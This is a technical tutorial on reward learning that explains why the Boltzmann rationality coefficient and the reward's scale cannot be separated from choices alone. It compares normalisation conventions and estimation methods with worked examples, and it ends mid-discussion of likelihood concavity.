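# Estimating the Boltzmann rationality coefficient and the reward together when the reward's scale is fixed

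## The Boltzmann choice model and why choices fix only a product

Reward learning means working out what a person wants from what the person does. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives every course of action a number, with higher numbers for better ones. A robot or other program can then try to make that number as large as possible. For most tasks, people find such a rule hard to write down, so researchers infer it from evidence. In preference learning, the evidence is comparisons, such as a person watching two motions of a robot arm and picking the better one. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the evidence is demonstrations, such as a person guiding the arm through the job by hand.

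People make mistakes and change their minds, so a learner that treated every choice as proof of what a person prefers would soon run into contradictions. Most reward learners therefore assume the Boltzmann model, in which a person picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and at large values the person nearly always picks the best option. Some papers call β the inverse temperature and write it as η, c or α.

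Under this model, choices depend on β and the reward only through their product, so a person with strong preferences who chooses carelessly can behave exactly like one with weak preferences who chooses carefully. Telling them apart requires an anchor, a constraint or known quantity that fixes the unit of reward.

### From two options to a sequence of actions

Take the simplest case first. A person compares options A and B, whose rewards are r(A) and r(B). The model gives

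P(A) = exp(β r(A)) / [exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B))].

Divide the probability of A by the probability of B, take the logarithm, and most of this disappears:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = β × (r(A) − r(B)).

The left side is the log odds of the choice. These log odds depend on the rewards only through their difference, so adding the same constant to every reward does not change them. That ambiguity is harmless and easy to remove, but the multiplier β causes difficulty.

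With more than two options the denominator gets one term for each. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed how far this form stretches. They treat a comparison as a choice from a set of two robot trajectories, and a demonstration as a choice from the set of all trajectories that the person could have shown. Switching a robot off becomes a choice between stopping and letting it carry on. In each case

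P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. If an option leads to several possible trajectories, r(c) stands for the expected reward. Rankings fit in as well: the Plackett-Luce model fills the first place by a Boltzmann choice among all the items, the second place by a Boltzmann choice among those left over, and so on down.

Demonstrations need one more idea when chance plays a part. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out that a person in an unpredictable environment cannot select a whole trajectory in advance, and can only choose an action, see what happens, and choose again. An action that pays little now may lead somewhere good, so its immediate reward is the wrong number to put in the exponential. The usual replacement is Q*(s, a), the total reward that the person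 can expect after taking action a in situation s and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)],

in which s′ is the next situation, E averages over chance, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The model of the person then says that P(a | s) is proportional to exp(β Q*(s, a)).

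Economists usually derive the exponential form of the Boltzmann model from random errors in how a person perceives the options. In the version given by Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the person perceives each option's worth plus a random error and picks the option that looks best. If the errors follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the choice probabilities take exactly the Boltzmann form. Economists call this the multinomial logit model, and statisticians call the version for pairs the Bradley-Terry model. Jeon and colleagues derive the same model by taking a person who settles for an expected reward within some slack ε of the best and finding the most random behaviour that achieves it. A larger slack gives a smaller β.

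The noise and the slack in the two derivations are amounts of reward, so β has units of one over reward. If a person has β = 2 when reward is measured in dollars, the same person has β = 0.02 when it is measured in cents. A value such as β = 2 is therefore meaningful only if the unit of reward is given.

### Likelihood, prior and posterior

A program that learns a reward from choices scores each candidate pair (β, r) by its likelihood, which is the probability that the model gives to the choices the person made. If the choices are independent, the likelihood is the product of their separate probabilities. Maximum-likelihood estimation selects the pair with the highest likelihood.

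A prior is a probability distribution over the candidates that represents how plausible the researcher finds each one before seeing any choices. It might assign equal probability to many reward functions, or higher probability to small rewards than to large ones.

The posterior, the distribution of belief after seeing the choices, is the prior multiplied by the likelihood and rescaled so that the total is one. Jeon and colleagues write this update for the reward alone, treating β as given. They add that the exact calculation is often infeasible, so much of the field approximates it or uses maximum likelihood instead.

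### The invariance

Let c be any positive number. Replace the reward r by c × r, and the coefficient β by β / c. Every exponent in the choice model becomes

(β / c) × (c × r) = β × r,

which is what it was before. Each term in the numerator and the denominator keeps its value, so every choice probability stays the same. That is the whole proof for comparisons and for choices among many options. The likelihood is a product of such probabilities, so it stays the same too, for this data set and for any other.

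Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data from the assumed model would determine it uniquely. Given a rich enough set of comparisons, the product βr is identified up to an additive constant, but β and the size of r are not identified separately. Collecting more choices does not help, because every pair (β / c, c × r) with c > 0 gives the same choice probabilities. The likelihood is therefore flat along the curve of these pairs, and any difference in how the posterior weights them comes from the prior, not from the data.

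Here is a data set small enough to do by hand. Suppose that reward is a weighted sum of two features of an option, r = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, where the numbers θ are the reward weights. Some pairs of options differ by one unit of feature 1 and in nothing else, and the person picks the option with more of it 88 times in 100. For pairs that differ by one unit of feature 2, the figure is 73 in 100. Write w = βθ for the scaled weights. The log odds give them directly:

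w₁ = log(0.88 / 0.12) = 1.99

w₂ = log(0.73 / 0.27) = 0.99

So w = (1.99, 0.99), which means feature 1 matters about twice as much as feature 2. If a new option has one unit more of feature 1 and one unit less of feature 2 than its rival, the log odds are 1.00 and the person should pick it about 73 times in 100. If it has one unit more of both, the person should pick it about 95 times in 100.

But these choices cannot determine how w splits into β and θ. The pair β = 1 and θ = (1.99, 0.99) reproduces the two frequencies exactly. So do β = 2 with θ half as large, about (1.00, 0.50), and β = 0.1 with θ = (19.9, 9.9). All three pairs also give the same predictions for the new options.

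Imposing structure on the reward can separate β from the reward's scale only if that structure rules out multiplying the reward by a constant. Lerner (2024) notes in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, a preliminary preprint, that an unrestricted cost function can already produce any distribution over trajectories, so an extra parameter looks redundant until the researcher imposes some structure on the cost. Requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of features is a strong restriction, but it leaves β just as redundant, because ten times a weighted sum is still a weighted sum.

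### What a learner does when it sets β to 1

Many papers never mention β. Ghosal and colleagues list several, including the 2017 work of Christiano and colleagues on learning from human comparisons, along with others that set β to a fixed value, often by rule of thumb. More recently, *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) also omits it, using a Plackett-Luce model of how users rank their objectives that exponentiates the user's preferences with no coefficient in front of them.

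Leaving β out is the same as setting it to 1. This doesn't worsen the fit, because choice probabilities depend only on the product βθ, but it makes the size of the estimated reward depend on how consistently the person chooses. For example, two people may have the same reward weights, θ = (1, 0.5), but one chooses with β = 2 and the other with β = 1. A learner that assumes β = 1 for both estimates weights of (2, 1) for the first person and (1, 0.5) for the second, so the first person wrongly appears to care twice as much about everything.

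Not knowing the reward's scale often does no harm. Doubling every reward leaves the best action unchanged, so a robot that serves one person and only has to pick the best action will act the same way. The scale matters when a program adds up the learned rewards of several people, because someone with twice the rationality coefficient gets twice the weight. It also matters when a program weighs the learned reward against something in another unit, such as money or time, because the balance then depends on how attentive the person was on the day of the experiment.

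Economists have long faced this problem in logit models. In his course note *Choice with multiple alternatives*, Bierlaire says that it is common to set the model's scale to 1 and estimate the coefficients, since only the products are identified. He warns that the scale still exists even though the data do not identify it, and that this matters most when the model is applied in a specific context. SAS's software manual *The BCHOICE Procedure* explains that such coefficients measure the effect of each variable relative to the spread of the unobserved noise. Setting the scale to 1 is itself a convention. Standard Gumbel noise has a variance of π²/6, about 1.6, so a logit coefficient is about 1.3 times as large as the same effect measured in standard deviations of the noise.

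### Which planners keep the confounding exact

For single choices, the invariance follows directly from the algebra. In sequential problems, the model uses a planner, a rule that turns the reward function into the values inside the exponential. If multiplying r by c also multiplies every Q by c, then dividing β by c restores the product βQ and every choice probability, so β and the reward's scale are exactly confounded. Some planners also use β to compute Q. For those, the confounding is exact if every Q is multiplied by c when r is multiplied by c and β is divided by c together.

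Multiplying the reward r by a positive constant c also multiplies Q* by c. If we multiply both sides of the Bellman equation for r by c, we can move c inside the maximum, because multiplying every number in a list by c multiplies the largest by c. So c × Q* satisfies the Bellman equation for the reward c × r. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1 or when the problem ends after a fixed number of steps, so c × Q* is the optimal Q-function for c × r.

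Soft value iteration is the other common planner. It assumes that the person will go on choosing noisily later, and it adds to the value of each situation a bonus for the entropy of the choice there. Entropy measures how spread out the choice probabilities are: zero when one action is certain, log 2 (about 0.69) for two equally likely actions. With a weight of 1/β on the entropy, the equations are

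Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = E[Q(s, a) − (1/β) log π(a | s)]

where π(a | s), the probability of action a, is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), and the average in the second line is over actions drawn from π. To see what β does here, multiply both lines by β and write q for βQ and v for βV. The equations turn into

q(s, a) = β r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)]

v(s) = log Σ exp(q(s, a)).

The coefficient now appears only as a multiplier of r. The choice probabilities depend on q alone, so they depend on β and r only through the product βr, and β and r are again exactly confounded.

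Now change one thing. Give the entropy term a fixed weight of 1 and let β go on multiplying Q in the choice rule. This is the form in Ghosal and colleagues' formula for demonstrations, where the value of a situation is the average of Q − log π while the policy uses exp(βQ). The same substitution gives

v(s) = log Σ exp(q(s, a)) + (β − 1) × H(s),

with H(s) for the entropy of the choice in situation s. At β = 1 the extra term vanishes and the two versions agree. At any other value β stands on its own, away from the reward, and the invariance breaks.

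A toy problem shows what that amounts to. A person goes left or right. On the left there is one further action, on the right there are two, and every reward is zero. The person has nothing whatever to gain or lose, and multiplying the reward by c changes nothing because it is zero already. The probability of going right, without discounting, is then:

| Planner | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
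| Q* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Soft values, entropy weight 1/β | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Soft values, entropy weight 1 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

In the last row, β becomes identified. A person who goes right eight times in nine gets an estimate of β = 3, which suggests a careful chooser even though neither option was better. The person may like to keep options open or may just tend to turn right, and the formula converts either tendency into a rationality coefficient.

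The weight of 1 on the entropy term fixes the unit of reward, because it assumes that one unit of entropy is worth exactly one unit of reward to the person. If a general weight α replaces the 1, the scale is free again, since (β / c, c × r, c × α) gives the same choices as (β, r, α). With α = 2, the estimate of β for the person in the toy problem is 1.5, and the fit is just as good. A researcher who uses this formula to estimate β and the reward together from demonstrations may well find a single best answer, but only because of how the entropy term was written, not because of evidence about the person. The line in Ghosal and colleagues' paper may just be a slip of notation. It matters little to their argument, since they estimate β from people or simulated choosers whose reward they already know, and their formulas for comparisons and for stopping a robot use reward without an entropy term,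 so the scaling holds.

### The claim that a calibration reward is necessary

Kaufmann and colleagues write in their survey that estimating the coefficient β requires a calibration reward function, because β is otherwise not identifiable. A calibration reward is one that the researcher gives to the person ("score these routes by length alone"), so the researcher already knows it when estimating β. For the lack of identifiability, they cite *Preselection Bandits* (2020) by Bengs and Hüllermeier, who also co-wrote the survey.

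That paper studies a program that shows a user a shortlist and records which item the user picks, as a search engine does. Each item has a positive utility v, and the user picks it with probability proportional to v raised to a power β, which the paper calls the degree of preciseness. Since v to the power β equals exp(β log v), this is the Boltzmann model with log v as the reward. Bengs and Hüllermeier note that the utilities and the power are "not separately identifiable", citing Train's 2009 textbook on discrete choice. This is the same invariance in another notation, since squaring every utility and halving the power leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

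The paper also deals with a different ambiguity, which is easy to confuse with this one. Multiplying all the scores (the utilities after raising to the power) by a common factor doesn't change the choice probabilities, so the paper sets the largest score to 1. This fixes the reward's additive constant but not β, because 1 to any power is 1. For example, utilities of 1 and 0.25 with a power of 1 give scores of 1 and 0.25, and so do utilities of 1 and 0.5 with a power of 2. In both cases the user chooses the better item 80% of the time.

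How the product is split can still change what the program ought to do. In one of the paper's examples, five items have utilities of 1, 0.681, 0.572, 0.543 and 0.171, and the power is 1. The best shortlist of three is items 1, 2 and 5, with an expected utility of 0.806, against 0.795 for items 1, 2 and 3. The weak fifth item belongs on the shortlist because it takes few picks away from the best one. If each utility is replaced by its square root and the power is set to 2, no record of the user's picks could reveal the difference. But by the paper's formula, items 1, 2 and 3 then have the higher expected utility, 0.885 against 0.882.

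*Preselection Bandits* fixes the power at a chosen value, which identifies the utilities without a calibration reward. The paper therefore supports the survey's claim that β and the reward cannot both be recovered from choices alone. The other half of the survey's sentence is too strong, because a calibration reward is only one of several possible anchors. Kaufmann and colleagues say elsewhere in the survey that calibrating with a known utility function is not feasible for most tasks. Ghosal and colleagues, who did calibrate this way, mention that one could instead fit β to choices made under an unknown reward by averaging over the possible rewards, though the prior would then have to supply the unit. Later sections describe these and other anchors, beginning with the easiest to apply, a rule that fixes the size of the reward weights by definition.

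## Fixing the scale by normalising the reward

A researcher can fix the unit of reward by requiring the reward weights θ to have some standard size. β is then the size of the scaled weights w = βθ divided by that standard size. This requires no extra data. But there are several reasonable definitions of size, and each gives a different β.

### Four conventions

The length of a list of weights, written ‖w‖, is the square root of the sum of their squares. If θ must have length 1, then

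β = ‖w‖ and θ = w / ‖w‖.

This rule allows both positive and negative weights. It fails to determine θ only when w = 0. In that case β is 0, the person chooses at random, and every θ fits the choices equally well. When w is close to 0, θ is defined, but a few more choices can change its direction a lot.

Another rule requires the absolute weights (the weights without their minus signs) to sum to one:

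β = Σ|wᵢ| and θ = w / Σ|wᵢ|.

It also fails only at w = 0. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) applied it in a program that learned reward functions for Atari games from ranked demonstrations. A later version of the program, in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), used length 1 instead.

If no weight can be negative, dividing the weights by their plain sum is enough to fix the scale. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this form in *The Missing Coefficients* to personalise a language model. They train one copy of the model for each of several qualities and blend the copies in proportion to the user's weights, so their method already requires weights that are non-negative and sum to one. Their temperature τ is 1/β, and they show that every non-negative w except zero corresponds to exactly one pair of weights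 and temperature. This normalisation fails for a user who dislikes one of the qualities. Dividing w = (2, −1) by its plain sum gives β = 1 and θ = (2, −1), which still has a negative weight, and w = (1, −2) gives a negative β.

The researcher can also set one chosen weight, say number k, to 1:

β = wₖ and θ = w / wₖ.

Setting the weight of feature k to 1 fails if the person does not care about that feature, or dislikes it. Suppose w₁ = 1.99 and the person picks the option with more of feature 2 only 52 times in 100. Setting the second weight to 1 gives β = 0.08 and θ₁ = 25. At 51 times in 100, β is 0.04 and θ₁ is 50. At 50, β is 0 and θ₁ is undefined, and at 49 β is negative, which describes a person who favours the worse option. The person's choices about feature 1 are the same in all four cases. A weak feature also makes the estimated ratios imprecise. A sensible researcher therefore picks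 a feature that clearly matters, and sets its weight to −1 if people dislike it.

Some IRL programs learn a separate reward for each state, meaning each situation the environment can be in, instead of weights on features. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, require these rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one over all states. If q(s) = βr(s) is the scaled reward of state s, then β = Σq(s) and r(s) = q(s)/β. This rule has a gap involving the additive constant, discussed below.

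The earlier two-feature example had w = (1.99, 0.99). Three of the conventions split it as follows (from the unrounded log odds):

| Convention | β | θ |
|---|---|---|
| Length 1 | 2.23 | (0.89, 0.45) |
| Absolute weights sum to 1 | 2.99 | (0.67, 0.33) |
| Second weight equal to 1 | 0.99 | (2.00, 1) |

Every row gives the same w, and so the same fit and predictions. A β of 2.99 in one paper and 0.99 in another may therefore describe the same person, so a value of β can't be interpreted without the paper's normalisation convention.

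### What β measures under each convention

Under each convention, β is the log odds that the person picks the better option in a particular comparison. With the second weight set to 1, the two options differ only by one unit of feature 2. Here β is 0.99, so the person picks the better option 73 times in 100. Under the absolute-sum rule, β is the largest log odds possible when no feature differs by more than one unit. The better option then has one unit more of both features, and the person picks it 95 times in 100. Under the length rule, β is the largest log odds possible when the vector of feature differences has length 1. The better option then has 0.89 more of feature 1 and 0.45 more of feature 2, and the person picks it 90 times in 100.

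These comparisons can rank people differently. For example, suppose person A has w = (2, 2) and person B has w = (3, 0.5).

| Convention | β for A | β for B |
|---|---|---|
| Length 1 | 2.83 | 3.04 |
| Absolute weights sum to 1 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| First weight equal to 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Second weight equal to 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

The same choices make B look more rational in two rows and A in the other two. The ratio of two people's coefficients is the same under every convention only if one person's w is a positive multiple of the other's. For example, a third person with w = (4, 4) would have twice A's β in every row.

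### Feature units

Suppose that feature 1 is the distance a robot keeps from a vase, in metres. If we measure it in centimetres instead, the same preference has a weight one hundred times smaller. So w changes from (1.99, 0.99) to (0.0199, 0.99), and under the length rule β drops from 2.23 to 0.99. In kilometres, β would be about 1,990. The person's behaviour and the predictions are the same in all three units.

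The absolute-sum rule has the same problem, with β falling from 2.99 to 1.01. Setting the second weight to 1 keeps β the same when feature 1's unit changes, but not when feature 2's does.

The usual remedy is to standardise the features by dividing each one by its standard deviation over a reference set of options. Measuring a feature in metres or centimetres then gives the same number. Subtracting the feature's mean as well doesn't change the result, because the mean cancels when two options are compared. Each scaled weight is the log odds for a difference of one standard deviation.

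Standardising replaces an arbitrary unit with one that depends on the reference set. If both features have a standard deviation of 1 in one set of options and 0.5 in another, the same person has β = 2.23 with the first set and β = 1.11 with the second. Shen and colleagues compute the means and standard deviations on separate data, so the unit does not depend on which comparisons a user answers. They then divide the feature differences between two outputs by the largest of them, so that the largest difference in every pair has size 1. This discards how far apart the outputs are, so if the differences in one pair are ten times those in another but in the same proportions, the model gives both pairs the same choice probability.

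β also depends on the number of features. Shen and colleagues use 29 qualities for summaries of radiology reports and 16 for short stories. If every quality has a scaled weight of 0.5 for a user, β is 14.5 for the summaries and 8 for the stories under the absolute-sum rule, and 2.69 and 2.00 under the length rule. β is higher for the summaries because there are more weights to add up, not because the user is more careful about radiology. Researchers therefore can't compare values of β from tasks with different features, or different numbers of them, unless they have a further reason to equate their units.

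### The additive constant comes first

Adding the same constant to every reward often leaves all choices unchanged, but it changes the length of the reward vector. In a ten-step task with two states, raising the state rewards from (0, 1) to (10, 11) adds exactly 100 to every trajectory's total, so the differences between trajectories stay the same. But the vector's length rises from 1 to 14.9. If the true scaled rewards are (0, 2), the length rule gives β = 2, whereas the scaled rewards (20, 22) imply the same choices and give β = 29.7.

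The researcher therefore has to fix the additive constant before the scale, for instance by setting the lowest reward to 0 or by subtracting the mean. The choice changes the length of the reward vector. The first method leaves (0, 2) with a length of 2, while the second turns it into (−1, 1), with a length of 1.41. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this step is needed only if some combination of the features is constant.

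In tasks where trajectories can differ in length, subtracting a constant from the reward at each step would change which policy is best, so this normalisation is not harmless. Brown and Niekum suspected that a small positive reward at every step would make long, useless games look good. They tested this with a policy for the game Breakout that never releases the ball. It scored nothing but kept the game going for 99,994 steps, until the emulator timed out. Their learned reward predicted an average return of 6,256 for this policy, against 21.5 for a partly trained policy that did score points.

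Requiring state rewards to sum to one also fails to fix the scale, because of the additive constant. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf say that this rule clearly separates the reward from the inverse temperature. It does rule out multiplying the reward alone, because the sum would no longer be one. But their model uses discounted rewards over an infinite horizon, where adding the same constant to every state's reward changes no choice. One can therefore add a constant, rescale the rewards so they sum to one, and adjust β to keep the choices the same. For two states, the rewards (0.3, 0.7) with β = 10, (0, 1) with β = 4 and (0.4, 0.6) with β = 20 all imply the same choices, because choices depend only on β times the difference between the rewards, which is 4 each time.

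The failure occurs because state rewards in a fixed-length task can never meet a condition of Shen and colleagues' proof that choices identify β. The proof requires the differences between options to point in enough directions to determine every weight, but an extra step in one state always means one fewer step in another. Setting the lowest reward to 0 as well solves the problem.

Bounding each reward between 0 and 1 does not fix the scale. The rewards (0, 1) with β = 4, (0, 0.5) with β = 8 and (0, 0.1) with β = 40 all satisfy the bound and imply the same choices. In this example, the bound only excludes values of β below 4, since no two rewards can differ by more than 1. Earlier work by Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf had this weakness because it gave each state's reward its own Beta prior, a distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. Requiring the weights to have length *at most* 1 has the same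 weakness.

The bound fixes the scale only if the researcher requires the lowest reward to be exactly 0 and the highest to be exactly 1. β is then the difference between the largest and smallest scaled rewards, so it depends only on the two extreme states. For example, scaled rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give β = 2. If the researcher adds a lava pit with a scaled reward of −50, β becomes 52, even though the person chooses among the other three states exactly as before.

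### What normalising achieves

Normalising makes β well defined, but it adds no information about the person beyond w. With two features, w consists of two numbers, and normalising rewrites them as β and the direction of θ. The direction is a single number because θ has length 1.

Suppose a person's w halves between morning and evening, either because they are tired or because they care half as much about everything. In both cases, β halves and θ stays the same under the length rule, so the whole change counts as a change in rationality only by convention.

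Normalising is still useful when a program has to compare many candidate rewards. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* draws 200,000 reward weight vectors from the posterior and predicts a policy's return under each. If the vectors had different lengths, the predicted returns would be on different scales and their average would mean little. Scaling every vector to length 1 puts the returns on a common scale, though the choice of normalisation can affect what the program does.

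For example, suppose the posterior is split evenly between a person who cares only about feature 1 and one who cares equally about both features. Under the length rule, the candidates are (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), with an average of (0.85, 0.35). Under the absolute-sum rule, they are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), with an average of (0.75, 0.25). Suppose the program can then give up one unit of feature 1 for 2.7 units of feature 2. This trade is worth +0.10 under the first average and −0.08 under the second, so a program that maximises the average reward would accept it under the length rule and refuse it under the absolute-sum rule. If w were known, the choice of convention would not change which trades the program accepts.

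Normalising the reward also makes it risky to leave out β. An unnormalised reward can grow to make up for the missing β, but once the reward's size is fixed, leaving out β assumes that the person's β is 1. Shen and colleagues show that setting the temperature to 1 in their model would restrict every choice probability to between 0.27 and 0.73. A length-1 rule with β = 1 could not fit the person in the two-feature example, who 88% of the time picks the option with more of feature 1, because θ₁ could not exceed 1 and the probability could not exceed 0.73.

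*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* fixes both the length of the reward weights and β at 1 for its Atari games. With β fixed, adding a constant to every trajectory's total reward leaves the likelihood of a ranking unchanged, but multiplying the reward by a constant does not, although the paper describes the likelihood as unaffected by any affine transformation. The same paper uses β = 50 in small gridworlds with four yes-or-no features, while its Atari rewards have 64 learned features summed over whole games. The rewards differ so much in size that β = 50 in the gridworlds need not mean more consistent choices than β = 1 in Atari.

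### Neural reward models

Most reward models for language systems are large neural networks. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) describe the standard design in *When Distance Distracts*. The network turns a prompt and a response into a list of numbers h, called an embedding, and a final layer computes the reward as a weighted sum, r = v·h + b.

Training normally omits β, which is equivalent to assuming a noise scale of exactly 1, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows. A well-trained model's scores are therefore scaled rewards, corresponding to w, as long as labellers have the same β in every comparison. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states this condition explicitly. If two responses' scores differ by 2, labellers prefer the higher-scoring one about 88% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single score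 can't be interpreted this way.

Giving the final weights v a length of 1 does not fix the reward's scale while the rest of the network is still learning, because the network can make its embeddings larger instead. Xie and colleagues note that the scale of embeddings can drift during training. Their method, NormBT, corrects for this drift, but it normalises the strength of each training update, not the reward. The Atari program avoids the problem by freezing the embedding before it estimates the last layer. However, the reward's unit still depends on the embedding, so a second network trained on the same comparisons could need a different β to make the same predictions.

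The researcher can instead normalise the scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists reward centring, which subtracts a running mean, among the remedies for weaknesses in reward models. Centring fixes the additive constant but does not fix the scale. If the researcher also divides the scores by their standard deviation over a reference set of responses, β becomes that standard deviation, which is the log odds with which labellers prefer a response one standard deviation better. A reference set of more similar responses gives a smaller β for the same labellers.

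Labellers usually compare two responses to the same prompt, so each prompt's rewards have their own free additive constant, and subtracting one overall mean does not remove these constants. Suppose a model gives scores of 0 and 1 to the responses for one prompt, and 10 and 11 for another. The standard deviation is 0.5 within each prompt but 5.0 over all four scores. Dividing by the overall standard deviation makes β ten times as large as dividing by the within-prompt one, even though the labellers' behaviour is the same.

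*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains software-writing agents partly on a model's comparisons of its own attempts. It fits Bradley-Terry scores separately for each group of attempts at the same task with the same outcome, because scores from different groups share no common scale. It then subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation.

This removes β along with the arbitrary constants. In a group of two attempts, the standardised scores are always about +0.71 and −0.71, whatever the original gap was. A gap of 0.1, which under the model gives the better attempt a 52% chance of being preferred, produces the same scores as a gap of 5, which gives it a 99% chance. This may be acceptable for ranking attempts within a task, but the standardised scores no longer show how decisive the comparisons were.

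*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* next sets scores near the middle to zero and squeezes the rest into the range from −1 to 1 with an S-shaped curve. The curve shrinks gaps between extreme scores more than equal gaps nearer the middle, so no single β can turn the squeezed scores back into the log odds of the original comparisons. A suitable β could undo multiplying every score by a constant, because that keeps the ratios between gaps.

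## Maximum-likelihood estimation with a normalised reward

Fixing the length of θ at 1 gives β a definite value, so a researcher can look for the pair (β, θ) that makes the observed choices most probable. For simple comparisons, this is ordinary logistic regression. Estimation is harder when the person plans ahead. The estimate of β can also be far too high when there are few choices or many features.

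### The score equation for β

Write xᵢⱼ for the features of option j in the person's i-th choice, and xᵢ for the features of the option that the person picked. Taking the logarithm of the likelihood turns the product over choices into a sum:

ℓ(β, θ) = Σᵢ [β θ·xᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(β θ·xᵢⱼ)]

Statisticians call the derivative of this function the score. Differentiating the first term with respect to β leaves the reward of the chosen option. Differentiating the second leaves the rewards of all the options, each weighted by its choice probability Pᵢⱼ:

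∂ℓ/∂β = Σᵢ [θ·xᵢ − Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ θ·xᵢⱼ]

The score for β is the total reward the person earned minus the total expected under the model, both calculated with the estimated reward. If the person earned more than expected, a higher β fits better. The estimate of β is the value at which the two totals are equal.

For example, the two-feature data have 100 comparisons for each feature, with θ = (0.89, 0.45). If the option with less of the feature is worth zero, the person's choices are worth about 111 in total. The model's expected total is about 91 at β = 1, which is too low, so β should rise. At β = 3 it is about 119, which is too high, so β should fall. At β = 2.23 the expected total matches the observed 111.

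Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, derive the same rule for demonstrations. They multiply the reward weights by β to get the scaled weights w. The derivative with respect to w is the feature total in the demonstrations minus the expected total under the model. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to β is this difference multiplied by the reward weights.

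That formula is exact when every action has a certain outcome. When chance plays a part, a person can also earn more than expected by being lucky. For the soft planner with entropy weight 1/β, the exact score of a single action is

∂ log π(a | s) / ∂β = G(s, a) − Σ π(a′ | s) G(s, a′),

where G(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and then choosing as the model does. This version credits the person for the action and ignores how it turned out. The difference between the two formulas averages out over many demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the corresponding objectives agree with unlimited data, and that they agree on any data set if outcomes are certain.

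### Two ways to compute the estimate

One procedure estimates w without any constraint and splits it afterwards:

1. For each comparison, subtract the features of the rejected option from those of the chosen one.
2. Fit a logistic regression to these differences, with no intercept. (An intercept would stand for a habit of picking whichever option comes first.)
3. Set β = ‖w‖ and θ = w / β.

Li and Xu (2026) point out in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* that maximum likelihood for comparisons with linear rewards reduces to logistic regression, so standard software can estimate w. Every non-zero w corresponds to exactly one pair (β, θ), so splitting the maximum-likelihood w gives the maximum-likelihood pair.

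The other procedure searches over β directly:

1. Choose a grid of values for β.
2. At each value, find the θ of length 1 that maximises the likelihood.
3. Plot the log-likelihood that this best θ achieves. The resulting curve is the profile likelihood.
4. Take the β at the peak as the estimate.

For the two-feature data the profile looks like this:

| β | Best θ | Log-likelihood | Drop from the peak |
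|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.86, 0.51) | −106.4 | 11.4 |
| 1.5 | (0.87, 0.49) | −98.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | (0.89, 0.46) | −95.3 | 0.3 |
| 2.23 | (0.89, 0.45) | −95.0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | (0.91, 0.42) | −95.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | (0.93, 0.38) | −97.9 | 2.9 |
| 4 | (0.96, 0.29) | −106.7 | 11.7 |

Values of β whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum form an approximate 95% interval, here 1.69 to 2.85. The 1.92 is half the 95% point of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The best θ also changes with β, so when the reward has a fixed length, a wrong value of β distorts the estimated trade-off between the features.

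Both procedures give the same answer for these data. The grid is more work, but it still applies when the researcher restricts θ in a way logistic regression can't handle, or when the planner uses β separately from the reward. With demonstrations, every step of either search also requires solving a planning problem. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) treats this as a two-level problem, in which an outer loop adjusts the reward and an inner loop computes how a person with that reward would act.

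A general-purpose optimiser can also adjust β and θ together. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) mentions joint estimation as an alternative to a fixed coefficient. The optimiser has to keep the size of θ fixed. Otherwise, gradient ascent in very small steps leaves ‖θ‖² − β² unchanged, so the starting point determines the answer. On the two-feature data, a run that starts with β = 1 and all weights at zero ends at β = 1.67, while a run that starts with β = 5 fits the choices equally well but ends at β = 5.02.

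The order of the updates can cause a similar problem. In their gridworld experiments, Beliaev and Pedarsani updated β only after θ had converged. They had several demonstrators of different quality, so the later update could still fit the differences between them. With one demonstrator and an unconstrained θ, that update would leave β at its starting value, because θ would already account for all of w.

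### When there is only one peak

An optimiser that climbs uphill reliably finds the maximum if the log-likelihood ℓ is concave, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere. For single choices with linear rewards, ℓ is concave in w. It is also concave in β when the reward is fixed, because its second derivative is minus the variance of the reward under the model's choice probabilities, summed over the choices, and a variance is never negative. For a person who plans with Q*, ℓ is likewise concave in β if the researcher already knows the reward, because the Q* values are then fixed numbers.

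If θ is unknown, the log-likelihood may no longer be concave when planning uses Q*. Q* is the value of the best plan, and each plan's value is linear in θ, so Q* is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex. The log-likelihood contains β times the Q* of the chosen action, and this convex term can make it curve upwards too.

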